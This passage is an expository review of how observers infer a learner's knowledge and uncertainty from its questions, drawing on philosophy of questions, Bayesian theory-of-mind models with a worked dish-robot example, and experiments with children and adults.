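# How people infer what a learning agent knows from the questions it asks

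## What can a question tell us about the agent that asks it?

When a person or a machine asks a question, listeners can infer what the asker knows, what it is unsure of and how well it has understood the subject. Teachers judge pupils partly by their questions, and users of robots and AI assistants do much the same when the system asks them what they want. Philosophers of language have explained why a question is normally a sign of ignorance, and roboticists have begun to measure what people conclude from a machine's questions.

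*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that learns to put away dishes. Its owner wants the dishes stacked, and wants the arm to carry them close to the table so they won't break if dropped. The robot learns these preferences by showing the owner two ways of doing the job and asking which is better. After several answers, it knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The owner sees only its questions. Suppose the next question shows two motions that both end with the plates on the stack, but the arm stays low over the table in one and swings the plates high in the other. The owner can reasonably conclude that the robot has learned where to stack the dishes and is still unsure how high to carry them.

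The robot is the *asker*, the agent, human or machine, that asks a question. The owner is the *observer*, the person who hears the question and uses it to judge what the asker knows. The observer often answers the question too, as the owner does here. The pair of motions is a *query*, which is any observable request for information, whether in words or as options to compare. People may use the word "question" even more broadly in everyday life. *On asking* (Flamini, 2026) reports a survey by the philosopher Lani Watson in which 66% of respondents saw a question in the behaviour of a woman who silently looks up and down a road before crossing.

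A *belief*, in the sense that matters here, is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to the possible states of the thing it is learning about. For the dish robot that thing is the owner's preferences. Let θ stand for one possible set of preferences, Q₁ … Qᵢ for the questions so far and q₁ … qᵢ for the owner's answers. The robot's belief is then

P(θ | Q₁, …, Qᵢ, q₁, …, qᵢ),

the probability of θ given everything the robot has asked and heard. *Uncertainty* is how widely a belief spreads over the possibilities. Habibian and colleagues put numbers on it by working out what the robot would do if it acted on its present belief. In their illustration the robot would place the dishes at an average distance of 0 from the stack, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a value from the average) of 0. It would carry them at an average height of 0.5, with a standard deviation of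 0.3. To say that the robot "knows" where to stack the dishes is shorthand for a belief with no spread left on that point.

The owner has a belief as well, and its object is the robot's belief. This is a *second-order belief*, which Habibian and colleagues write as

P(z | Q₁, …, Qᵢ, q₁, …, qᵢ₋₁),

where z is a compact summary of what the robot may have learned, such as the averages and standard deviations above. The answers stop one short of the questions because the owner interprets the latest question before answering it.

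Second-order beliefs depend on *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, wants and other mental states to others. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Knowledge before Belief*, trace the field's preoccupation with belief to the debate over a 1978 paper in which Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They insist on distinguishing knowledge from belief. Unlike beliefs, which can be false, knowledge must be true, so an observer can credit an asker with knowing only things the observer also takes to be true. The owner's second-order belief also shapes the owner's *mental model*, a working picture of what the system knows and how it will behave. An owner who thinks the arm is still uncertain about the height will expect it to sometimes lift the plates too high, and may stand ready to catch one.

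### Four things an observer may infer

"It hasn't understood yet" can mean several different things, and good evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

The easiest thing to infer from a question is usually what the asker is unsure about. Someone who asks "What time does the bus come?" doesn't know when the bus comes, but may or may not know where it goes. When a robot asks a person to choose between two motions, the person has to compare them to work out what the robot is asking about. The robot seems unsure about whatever differs between the motions and sure about whatever stays the same. This is less reliable than inferring the topic from words, because two motions can differ in several ways at once. If the high motion had also left the plates scattered over the table, the owner might well have thought the robot was still confused about stacking. Habibian and colleagues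 set out to prevent this kind of mistake.

It can be much harder to judge how unsure the asker is. Someone with no idea and someone who is nearly certain can both ask "Is it snowing?" Speakers can show which way they lean by adding a hedge. Gaszczyk (2023) points out in *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions* that "I believe that it's snowing, but is it snowing?" makes sense. The range of answers a question offers also helps. A colleague who asks whether the meeting is on Tuesday or Wednesday has less left to find out than one who asks when it is. Similarly, an owner might infer that the robot is less sure when the gap between the two carrying heights is larger, but this works only if the robot does choose wider gaps when it is less sure.

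A question also has presuppositions, which *The Hermeneutic Priority of Which Question?* (Dickman, 2021) explains as propositions that must be true if the question is to have a true answer. "Is it raining?" presupposes only that it is either raining or not, so an observer learns nothing from that presupposition. "Which US Presidents were generals?" tells the observer more, because the asker evidently believes that some of them were. Presuppositions can also be false, as in Gaszczyk's example, "When did Pompey cross the Rubicon?" An observer who knows that it was Caesar who crossed it learns that the asker is mistaken about something they weren't asking about. Similarly, if both of the dish robot's motions put the plates on the wrong shelf, the owner sees that the robot is confidently mistaken about the shelf, and choosing either motion won't correct it.

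Finally, observers judge how competent the asker is in general. Two guests offer to bake in a friend's kitchen. One asks how to turn the oven on, and the other asks whether it runs hot. Both lack a fact about this oven, but the second guest has probably baked in many others. Dickman also remarks that some questions indicate a superior grasp of a subject. This is a large inference, though, because the observer generalizes from one question to a whole field of skill, and needs some idea of what beginners and experts in that field tend to ask. The inference is even larger with the dish robot. Its belief covers one owner's preferences about stacking and height, so an owner who decides from a good question that the robot is "good in the kitchen" has no evidence about knives or glasses.

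### Why a question is evidence at all

The standard account comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1969 set out what has to hold for someone to ask a question successfully. Dickman summarises his four conditions:

1. *Propositional content.* There is no limit on what the question may be about.
2. *Preparatory condition.* The asker does not know the answer, and does not believe that the other person will provide it without being asked.
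3. *Sincerity condition.* The asker wants the information.
4. *Essential condition.* The utterance is an attempt to get the information from the hearer.

An observer's inference rests mainly on two conditions, that the asker doesn't know the answer and that the asker wants to know it. If people mostly ask questions when both conditions hold, then a question is evidence of both.

Ordinary speech suggests that people expect each other to ask whether something is so only if they do not know the answer. Gaszczyk discusses this widely held norm, which explains why "It's snowing, but is it snowing?" sounds incoherent, why a hearer may protest "You know the answer!", and why a person who asks while knowing can mislead. The protest is sometimes mistaken. In one of Gaszczyk's examples, somebody asks whether there is milk in the fridge, is reminded that they did the shopping yesterday, and apologises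 for having forgotten. The question accurately reflected what the asker knew at that moment, even though the hearer's memory of the shopping trip suggested otherwise.

Double-checking is harder to reconcile with the norm that people should ask only about what they don't know. Some philosophers hold that a person who checks again doesn't know the answer, while others hold that the person does know and the norm is wrong. An observer doesn't need to settle this dispute to see that someone who asks a question may already be almost sure of the answer.

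Many questions do not imply that the asker lacks the answer. Nielsen (2020), in *Expanding Searle's analysis of interrogative speech acts*, sorts them by whether the asker already has access to the answer and whether the asker expects a reply. The labels and examples below are simplified.

| Kind of question | Asker has the answer | Asker expects a reply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | No | Yes | "Is the cake vegan?" |
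| Exam question | Yes | Yes | A teacher asks for the capital of Mali |
| Rhetorical question | Yes | No | "Is the Pope a Catholic?" |
| Therapeutic question | No | No | A counsellor asks what a client is really afraid of |

Only the ordinary request meets all of Searle's conditions, so an observer has to decide which kind of question was asked before inferring what the asker knows. The context usually makes this clear, but not always. Nielsen discusses a conversation in which a mother asks her son Russ whether he knows who is going to a meeting. Russ thinks she is about to tell him, so he asks her who. He has assumed that she already knows the answer, and he gives her the names he can think of only after she says she doesn't.

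People's sense of what counts as a real question does little to prevent this sort of error. In Watson's survey, 84% of respondents saw a question when a teacher who obviously knows the answer counts out ten pencils, removes two and asks a pupil how many are left. Only 38% saw one when a woman mutters "how are you" to a colleague whose wellbeing doesn't interest her. Flamini concludes that respondents look for an attempt to get an answer. He therefore widens Searle's sincerity condition so that a sincere asker wants the answer either to settle a question in their own mind or to raise it in someone else's. On this account the teacher is sincere, but her question is still no evidence that she lacks the answer.

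Habgood-Coote (2025), in *Asking a Question is a Proposal in Shared Inquiry*, goes further and rejects the view that asking inherently expresses ignorance. He cites Frederick Douglass, who in 1852 asked an audience what the Fourth of July is to the American slave and then answered the question himself. He also cites David Hilbert, who in 1900 presented his fellow mathematicians with problems that nobody in the hall could solve. Habgood-Coote argues that to ask a question is to propose a joint inquiry, in which the hearer, the speaker or both may supply the answer. This seems right about Douglass and Hilbert. An observer can still usually infer ignorance from a question, because the inference requires only that askers have a strong tendency not to know the answer, and Habgood-Coote himself treats the question about the bus as the ordinary case. But that tendency will be weaker in classrooms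 and lecture halls than at bus stops.

The dish robot probably does not want anything in Searle's sense, and it does not follow social norms about asking, but its questions can still be evidence of what it knows, depending on how it selects them. If it favours questions about whatever its belief leaves open, a question about height is a sign that it is uncertain about height. If it drew its questions at random, it would vary height and stacking alike whatever it had learned, and the owner would be wrong to interpret its questions as if a person had asked them.

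### Checking the inference

To check whether an observer's conclusion is right, researchers need something to compare it with. For a human learner, this is usually a test. The observer hears the learner's question and writes down what the learner seems to know and not know. The learner then answers test items on the same points, and the researcher compares the results with what the observer wrote. If the learner receives an answer to the question before the test, the gap that prompted it may already be gone.

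Tests also measure some of the four targets better than others. Gaszczyk notes that in an exam the answer goes on record and hesitation does not count. A pupil who is sure that Caesar crossed the Rubicon in 49 BC therefore gets the same mark as one who guesses it. Researchers can use such a test to check an observer's judgement of what the learner gets right and, with enough items, of the learner's general competence. To check a judgement of how unsure the learner is, they also have to ask how confident the learner is and rely on the learner's own report.

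If a machine stores its belief explicitly, the researcher can save its probabilities when it asks a question and compare them more directly with what the observer thinks. Habibian and colleagues did this with 50 people, who watched a robot's questions and rated how well it had learned each of three preferences, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood). The stored belief shows what the robot is unsure about, how unsure it is and what it treats as settled, without the researcher having to give it an exam. To measure competence outside the task, the researcher would still have to try the robot on other work.

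Owners who misjudge what the robot knows will either stop teaching it too early or keep giving lessons it no longer needs. They may also check the wrong thing, such as watching how the robot stacks the plates while it carries them too high above the table.

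## How would an ideal observer reason from a question to a belief?

The dish robot's owner can't see what the robot believes, but can reason back to it from the robot's questions. Suppose the robot asks how high to carry the plates. The owner can compare how likely it would be to ask this if it were unsure of the height with how likely it would be if it had already settled the height. Beliefs that make the question likely become more credible once the robot asks it, and those that make it unlikely become less credible. An *ideal observer* is an imaginary observer who does this perfectly, with an exact probability for everything the robot might believe and everything it might ask. Researchers compare real people with such an observer to see how much people learn from a question and how much they miss.

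Cognitive scientists call this approach *Bayesian theory of mind*. They first model how an agent with a particular belief and particular wants would act. They then invert the model with Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a question, the rule is

P(belief | question) ∝ P(question | belief) × P(belief).

P(belief) is the probability the observer gave the belief before the question was asked, and P(question | belief) is the probability that an agent with that belief would ask the question. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two probabilities for every belief the agent might have, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) calls this *inverse planning* because the observer starts from an action and works back to the plan behind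 it.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spots. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and goes round a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. He then goes back to the Korean truck. People who watch an animation of this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and thought the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot, although no Mexican truck ever appears. His walk round the building, like a question, was a way to get information, and viewers could infer from it both what he believed and what he wanted.

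For a single action, Baker and colleagues write the inference as

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The observer starts with probabilities for the agent's initial belief B₀, its desires D and the situation S. The observer then works out what the agent can see from where it stands (P), how this changes its belief from B₀ to B₁ (B stands for both beliefs together), and how likely an agent with that belief and those desires would be to take the action A. Beliefs and desires both appear in the term for the action, so the observer has to infer them jointly. The same is true of questions. To judge how unsure the robot is about height, the owner must also consider how much the robot has to gain from getting the height right.

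### When a question is worth asking

To work out how likely a robot is to ask something, the observer needs a measure of how much the answer would teach it. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possibility and the result is in bits. A robot that thinks a low carry and a high carry equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty, as much as there is in the toss of a fair coin. If it is 89% sure of the low carry, it has about half a bit, and if it is certain it has none.

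*Information gain* is the expected fall in the asker's uncertainty once the question is answered:

IG(Q) = H(before) − Σ P(q) × H(after answer q).

The sum averages over the answers q that the asker might get, because the asker has to decide whether to ask before it knows the answer. A robot that is already certain of the height gains nothing by asking. A robot that considers two heights equally likely gains 1 bit if the owner's answer is sure to settle the height. If the owner picks the wrong motion one time in ten, that robot will be only 90% sure afterwards, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the gain is 0.53 bits.

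Bits measure how much an asker would learn, but not whether the answer matters or how much trouble it is to get. A simple way to include both is

worth of Q = value of knowing × IG(Q) − cost of asking,

with the cost covering time, effort and any embarrassment. The chance of asking Q is then proportional to exp(β × worth). Questions worth more are more likely, but the agent doesn't always choose the best one, and β sets how consistently it does. Baker and colleagues use the same kind of rule for the student's steps and choose the β that best fits people's judgements. When β is 0 the agent picks at random.

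### A worked example

Suppose the robot may be unsure of height only, stacking only, both or neither, and the owner gives each possibility a probability of 1/4. The owner then starts with a probability of 0.50 that the robot is unsure of height, and the same for stacking. The robot can ask about height, ask about stacking or stay silent. Assume that an unsure feature carries 1 bit of uncertainty, that each bit learned is worth 1, and that asking a question subtracts 0.5. Asking about an unsure feature is then worth 0.5, asking about a known one −0.5, and silence 0. With β at 2, the weights on these choices are e¹ ≈ 2.72, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁰ = 1.

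A robot unsure only of height puts a weight of 2.72 on asking about height, 0.37 on asking about stacking and 1 on silence. These weights total 4.09, so the robot asks about height with probability 2.72 / 4.09, or about 0.67. The table shows the same calculation for each possibility and the result of applying Bayes' rule.

| The robot is unsure of | Prior probability | Chance that it asks about height | Probability after a height question | Probability after silence |
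|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height only | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Stacking only | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

After the robot asks about height, the probability that it is unsure of height is 0.78, the sum of the probabilities of "height only" and "both". The probability that it is unsure of stacking falls from 0.50 to 0.37, even though it hasn't asked about stacking.

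The figure falls because the robot could have asked about stacking and didn't. If its only options were to ask about height or stay silent, a height question would leave the stacking figure at 0.50. The topics an asker doesn't raise are therefore also evidence, but only if the asker could have raised them. If a robot can't show its owner two different stacks, the owner shouldn't take its silence about stacking as a sign that it knows how to stack.

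### How stakes and costs can look like uncertainty

Now suppose that the plates are heirlooms and knowing the height is twice as valuable. A height question is now worth 1.5 to a robot that is unsure of height. When the robot asks one, the probability that it is unsure of height rises to 0.85, but the probability that it is unsure of stacking falls only to 0.45. A robot unsure of both features would now ask about height 84% of the time, up from 42%, so a height question is much weaker evidence that the robot has learned to stack. An owner who hasn't realised how much the height matters to the robot will still put the probability that it is unsure of stacking at 0.37, and will be too ready to believe that it has finished learning to stack.

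High stakes can also hide how unsure the asker is. Half a bit of uncertainty worth 2 per bit makes a question as attractive as a full bit worth 1 per bit. A robot that is 89% sure of the height and is carrying heirlooms will therefore ask as readily as one that has no idea and is carrying ordinary plates, so the owner can't tell the two apart from the question alone.

When the penalty for asking is larger, a question is stronger evidence that the robot is unsure, and silence is weaker evidence that it knows. With no penalty, a question about height raises the probability that the robot is unsure of height only to 0.74, since even a robot that knows the answer loses nothing by checking. With a penalty of 1.5, the probability rises to 0.85. Silence lowers it to 0.28 with no penalty, to 0.33 with a penalty of 0.5 and to only 0.44 with a penalty of 1.5. Similarly, a pupil who says nothing in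 a relaxed tutorial has probably understood more than one who says nothing in front of two hundred people.

A robot may stay silent for reasons other than knowing the answer. It may be indifferent. If the value of knowing is zero, a question is worth −0.5 whatever the robot believes, so the owner can learn nothing from its silence about what it knows. The robot may also be wrong without realizing it. If it is certain of the wrong height, it expects to gain nothing by asking, so it is as quiet as a robot that is certain of the right one. In the table, silence raises the probability that the robot is sure of both features from 0.25 to 0.47, but the owner needs other evidence to judge whether it is right about them.

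### Do people ask when the model expects them to?

All of this depends on the model's assumption about when agents ask. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assumption on people. In the first experiment, 125 participants chose how to reply to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" The bar had four or eight drinks, half of one kind and half of another, and the customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one of them. Participants could list everything, list one kind or ask what the customer wanted. With eight drinks, they asked more often if they were unsure of the customer's taste. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and participants who were unsure tended to list all four drinks.

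Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with *expected regret*, the amount an agent loses on average by acting now instead of with full information. Unlike information gain, regret counts only uncertainty that could lead to a worse action. In their model, an answer that fits the customer is worth 1, an answer about the wrong kind of drink is worth 0, and the full list is worth 1 minus the effort of listing. They estimated this effort by fitting the model to the responses, and got about 0.32 for eight drinks and 0.11 for four. A bartender with no idea of the customer's taste does best to list everything, so the expected regret equals the effort. With four drinks, listing is also best when the customer's taste is fairly predictable, so the regret is 0.11 and the reason to ask is equally strong in both cases. With eight drinks and a predictable customer, guessing is better, and the regret is about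 0.17, roughly half that of a bartender with no idea.

The fitted model matched how often people asked. It predicted less accurately which answer they gave when they didn't ask, because participants tended to choose the kind of drink the story had mentioned last. Versions that left out either the uncertainty or the effort of listing fitted the data worse, which supports including both in the formula for a question's worth.

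In one scenario from a second experiment, with 120 participants, a friend says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to open each cabinet, ask which one it was or do something else. Their ratings for asking were about 20 points higher with two cabinets than with one, but no higher with three than with two. In other scenarios a mistake was serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, but this raised the ratings for asking by only about 4 points. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and compare the possible actions only if they do. If so, a question shows that the asker is uncertain but gives little information about how uncertain.

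The researchers tested only a narrow range of uncertainty, though, from 1 bit with two equally likely cabinets to about 1.6 bits with three. It would be worth repeating the experiment with twenty. Participants also predicted their own behaviour, which may differ from what they would do in a real kitchen. And the researchers varied the drawbacks of mistakes and long answers, but not those of asking. They mention one such drawback, looking incompetent in front of a superior, but the experiments don't show how much it would discourage people from asking.

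### Do people draw the inferences the model draws?

Baker and colleagues tested the other half of the model, the step from behaviour back to beliefs. Sixteen participants watched 73 animations like the one of the student and rated how much he liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match. For beliefs, the correlation fell to about −0.02 in a simplified model where the student always knew where the trucks were, and to 0.10 in one where walking took no effort. So people seem to allow for what an agent may not know and for the effort of finding out.

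However, a formula that used only the direction of the student's movements, and no mental states, predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model, with a correlation of 0.77. It did worse on desires, at 0.62, and its predictions for beliefs fell mostly into two clusters, while people's ratings varied more finely. A second experiment supports the full model more strongly. In it, 176 participants watched someone search for food and had to work out where three hidden carts were, which required considering what the person must have seen at each turn. The full model's correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement formula.

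*From information-seeking actions (and their costs)* (Aboody and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) comes closer to the formula for asking a question. Forty adults saw an explorer choose whether to fetch a map before looking for treasure on an island. An explorer who doesn't know where the treasure is may skip a map that is too hard to reach, and one who does know may still pick up a map lying nearby. Participants judged how much the explorer knew and how much the explorer thought the map would show. Their answers correlated at 0.86 with a model in which explorers weigh information gain against the effort of reaching the map.

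A later preprint, *People can infer the magnitude of other people's knowledge*, reports two experiments in which the agent's actions never revealed exactly what it knew. Participants could still judge how much it knew, and their judgements again matched a model of agents who weigh how valuable information is to them. By the same reasoning, the dish robot's owner might correctly sense that it has learned a good deal without knowing whether it learned about height or stacking. That would help somewhat in deciding whether to stop teaching, but very little in deciding what to check.

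Children seem to take effort into account before they start school. Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger, in *In Pursuit of Knowledge* (2021), showed 48 four- and five-year-olds two puppets, one strong and one weak, who both declined to lift a box and see what was under it. When asked which puppet already knew, 75% of the children chose the strong one, who could have looked easily. When both puppets did lift the box, two thirds of another 48 children said that the weak one, who had to struggle, was the one who really wanted to know. Control studies in which the experimenter never offered the puppets the second box suggest that the children weren't just assuming that strong puppets know more.

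The agents in all these studies were puppets, cartoons or characters in a story, and had no real beliefs. A high correlation therefore shows that people agree with the model, but can't show that they are right. In *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) used real people who were trying to learn something. They filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to find out either how many objects were inside or what shape they were. A hundred observers then watched pairs of silent clips with the faces hidden and judged which volunteer was trying to learn the number and which the shape. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

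The box held coins when the volunteers were counting and a single solid when they were judging shape, so observers might have been responding to how the contents moved. Croom and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same 20 small cubes in the box every time, and observers' accuracy was 64%. It stayed at 64% when observers got only two sentences of explanation. In another version, most volunteers gave at least one wrong answer, but observers could still tell what the volunteers were trying to learn, even when a volunteer got both answers wrong.

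Droop and Bramley (2022), in *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, found more of a difference between good and bad learners. Players moved objects around on a screen to discover either the force between two of them or which was heavier. Droop and Bramley then asked 110 adults to watch recordings and identify each player's goal. Observers were more accurate when the player was successful, and when the goal was the force rather than the mass. Perhaps a player who doesn't know how to test for mass makes movements that would suit either goal.

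Both studies measure how accurately observers judge what someone wants to find out, but not how accurately they judge how unsure that person is. The experiments show that people reason much as the model does when judging uncertainty, though they don't establish how often those judgements are correct.

### What the model asks of an observer

Baker and colleagues present their model as an account of the conclusions people reach, and leave open how people reach them. They don't claim that people do the whole calculation in their heads, since even computers can't, in general, plan exactly under uncertainty. They suggest that someone watching the student might first assume that he could have expected anything in the far spot, infer from his path which food he likes, and then use that to infer what he had expected.

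Even this shortcut needs a list of the agent's possible beliefs. The dish example has only four entries because it has two features, each settled or open. With ten features there would be 1,024, and more if the robot could be slightly unsure of some and very unsure of others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, point out that in open-ended situations nobody supplies such a list and that it could be infinitely long. Their program uses a language model to propose a few likely beliefs and discards the implausible ones before it applies Bayes' rule. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, add that every probabilistic model so far describes a particular agent doing a particular task. People can switch between agents and tasks without anyone building a new model for them, as when a teacher answers a pupil's question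 about fractions and then a colleague's about the photocopier.

The owner of the dish robot would also need to know what else it could have asked, how useful each answer would be to it, how much of a drawback asking was, and how consistently it chooses. The example gave all of these, but a first-time owner would have to guess them. Unsurprisingly, roboticists often assume a much simpler observer when they design a robot's questions, and listeners in everyday life fall back on shortcuts.

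The assumption that askers choose their questions well is probably the riskiest. Baker and colleagues made 78 animations and excluded five from the analysis because the behaviour in them didn't fit a rational agent. They also suggest that people may expect others to act more rationally than they do. Beginners often ask about whatever caught their attention last, and an observer who thinks they chose the question carefully will assume they understand everything they didn't ask about. If the dish robot picks its questions at random, a question about height leaves the probability that it is unsure about stacking at 0.50, but an owner who thinks it chooses carefully will put that probability at 0.37.

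## What do listeners assume about someone who asks?

The shortcuts that listeners take in everyday conversation seem to rest mainly on the assumptions that the asker knows it lacks the answer and is asking to get it. Experiments with children and adults show how strongly people hold these two assumptions and what they conclude when one is false.

### Knowing that you don't know

*How do we interpret questions?* (Aguirre, Brun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the first assumption with the example of John, who leaves his laptop on the kitchen table and his phone in the table's drawer. While he is out, his friend Melissa moves both to his room. John comes back, sees that the laptop is gone and asks her, "Where is it?" He doesn't know where either object is, but he still thinks his phone is in the drawer, so he must be asking about the laptop.

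John doesn't know where the laptop or the phone is, but he is only aware of not knowing where the laptop is. This awareness is called *Socratic ignorance*, after Socrates, who stressed the importance of recognising one's own ignorance. Melissa has to keep track of what John knows he doesn't know to work out which object he means. If she uses *simple knowledge tracking*, and notes only what he does and doesn't know, she will think he is as likely to mean the phone as the laptop.

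Strictly, every request for information depends on Socratic ignorance, the awareness that one doesn't know something, since nobody looks for a fact they think they already have. But listeners can usually reach the same interpretation with less effort by simply tracking what the asker knows. Aguirre and colleagues wanted to know which approach listeners use, and whether this changes as children grow up.

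The first experiment tested 18 toddlers of about two and a half. An experimenter put one of two identical balls in a box with no back, which let her see inside from her side of the table, and the other in a box with a solid back. She then left to answer her phone, and a colleague moved both balls behind curtains, where the child could see them but the experimenter couldn't. When she returned, she could see that the open box was empty but couldn't tell that the other ball had moved. She asked, "Where is the ball?" Seven of the 17 toddlers who pointed chose the ball from the open box first, and seven of the 18 looked at it first, about what guessing would produce.

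Aguirre and colleagues report an effect size, g, which is the share of people who chose the expected object minus the share expected from guessing. With two options, 0 means chance and 0.5 means a perfect score. The toddlers scored −0.09 for pointing and −0.11 for looking. They showed no sign of using Socratic ignorance, but this pilot couldn't show whether they used simple knowledge tracking, because it had no version they could solve that way.

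Older participants watched films. An actor puts two unfamiliar objects into the two middle boxes in a row of four and goes away. A hand then moves each object to the box at its end of the row. The actor comes back, looks around and asks for one of the objects by a made-up name, as in "Where is the tralet?" Viewers can see into every box throughout, while the actor can see only into boxes that have no back. The researchers changed which boxes those were, to produce three versions:

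- *First-order:* the actor can see one object in its new place but not the other. Simple knowledge tracking is enough to show that the question is about the one out of sight.
- *Second-order:* the actor can see neither object, but can see that one of the middle boxes is now empty. Only Socratic ignorance picks out the object that used to be there.
- *Heuristic:* the actor can see one object in its new place, and has no sign that the other has moved, because it started in a middle box with a solid back. The actor knows where one object is and wrongly thinks he knows where the other is.

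Seventy-two children aged five to seven and 384 adults each saw one version. Adults also rated how certain they were of their choice. In the table, the expected object in the heuristic version is the one the actor can't see.

| Version | Viewers | Chose the expected object | Effect size (g) | Average certainty (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Children | 15 of 16 | 0.44 | – |
| First-order | French adults | 62 of 64 | 0.47 | 75 |
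| First-order | British adults | 56 of 64 | 0.37 | 82 |
| Second-order | Children | 31 of 56 | 0.05 | – |
| Second-order | French adults | 45 of 64 | 0.20 | 58 |
| Second-order | British adults | 53 of 64 | 0.33 | 61 |
| Heuristic | British adults | 59 of 64 | 0.42 | 77 |
| Heuristic, with "none of the above" as an option | British adults | 57 of 64 | 0.56 | 71 |

Almost all the children succeeded in the first-order version, but children did no better than chance in the second-order one. Eye-tracking showed the same pattern. When a voice named the object, children spent 68% of the time looking at the right one after the first-order film (0.65 standard deviations above chance) and 50% after the second-order film (0.02 below). Seventeen of the children who saw the second-order film had scored at least 7 out of 8 on separate tests of reasoning about what one person thinks another knows or believes.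 Only nine of them chose the right object, so children who can reason in this way don't necessarily do it when they hear a question.

Adults could use Socratic ignorance, but were less certain when they had to. The effect size was 0.29 among French adults and 0.41 among British adults, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that everyone who saw the first-order film was more certain than everyone who saw the second-order film. French adults also made more mistakes in the second-order version, but British adults didn't make significantly more. Aguirre and colleagues can't say why the groups differed.

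### Asking about something you think you know

The heuristic version produced the most surprising result. The actor had no apparent reason to ask about either object, yet 59 of 64 adults decided he was asking about the one that had moved without his knowledge. They were much more certain of this than viewers of the second-order film were of the correct answer. The researchers then repeated the experiment with "none of the above" as a third option, in case people had picked that object only because they had to pick something. Three of 64 chose the new option.

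Aguirre and colleagues conclude that adults, like children, rely mainly on simple knowledge tracking, and suggest four reasons. Simple tracking takes less mental effort. The quick, automatic processes that register what others have seen may be unable to represent a person's awareness of their own ignorance. Listeners also usually have better evidence that someone lacks a fact than that the person has noticed the gap. And asking a question implies that the asker knows what information would be useful, which may lead listeners to overlook signs that the asker doesn't. They add that the resulting mistakes do little harm. If Melissa tells John where his phone is, he still learns something, and he can ask again about the laptop.

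However, the heuristic result doesn't quite prove that people ignore Socratic ignorance. An ideal observer would treat the question as evidence. People rarely ask where something is while looking at it, but they may well ask about something they put away, because they have forgotten which box they used or suspect that someone has moved it. The object the asker can't see is therefore the better guess, even for an observer who reasons perfectly about what the asker knows he doesn't know. The drop in certainty in the second-order version is stronger evidence for the researchers' conclusion, because adults hesitated there even though reasoning from Socratic ignorance would have given them a clear answer.

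Whichever explanation is right, these adults readily believed that a man was asking about something he had no reason to think was missing. An observer who does the same with a pupil's question will assume the pupil noticed a gap that only the observer noticed.

### Is it easier to track knowledge than belief?

Phillips and colleagues offer a broader reason why simple knowledge tracking might come first. They think people have a separate, simpler way to represent what others know, which doesn't require representing beliefs. On the traditional view, by contrast, people work out what someone knows by first working out what that person believes, then checking whether the belief is true and meets the other conditions for knowledge. Phillips and colleagues review evidence that other primates track what their companions know but not what they believe, that children attribute knowledge at an earlier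 age than belief, and that adults judge what someone knows faster than what someone believes.

Knowledge might be simpler to represent than belief partly because there are fewer possibilities to consider. John could believe that his keys are in his car, his shoe or Timbuktu, but he can know only where they really are. People can also credit others with knowledge they lack themselves. For example, someone can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without knowing where to buy one themselves. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the main purpose of representing others' knowledge is to learn from them, which requires a sense of who knows what.

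This would help to explain why Melissa might treat the phone and the laptop alike. She can register that John doesn't know where the phone is just by comparing what he has seen with where it really is, but to realise that he won't ask about it, she has to represent his false belief that it is still in the drawer. The argument supports Aguirre and colleagues only indirectly, though. Socratic ignorance, or knowing that you don't know something, is also a kind of knowledge, so knowledge could be more basic than belief even if people found Socratic ignorance easy to think about.

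The evidence from children can also be disputed. Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues (2020), in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task*, point out that infants as young as 15 months appear to understand false beliefs in experiments that record where they look or what they do. Yet most three-year-olds fail when an adult asks them directly about a false belief. Baratgin and colleagues suspect that many of these children understand the belief but misunderstand why the adult is asking. If so, tests that rely on such questions make belief attribution appear to develop later than it does.

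### When a question sounds like a test

The usual test is a story in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a green cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a blue one. The experimenter then asks, "Where will Maxi look for the chocolate?" The right answer is the green cupboard, but most three-year-olds choose the blue one. Baratgin and colleagues argue that a child of this age treats an unfamiliar adult at school as a kind of teacher, and teachers ask questions to find out whether pupils have followed the story. A child who wants to show that they know where the chocolate is, or who wants to help Maxi find it, will say the blue cupboard.

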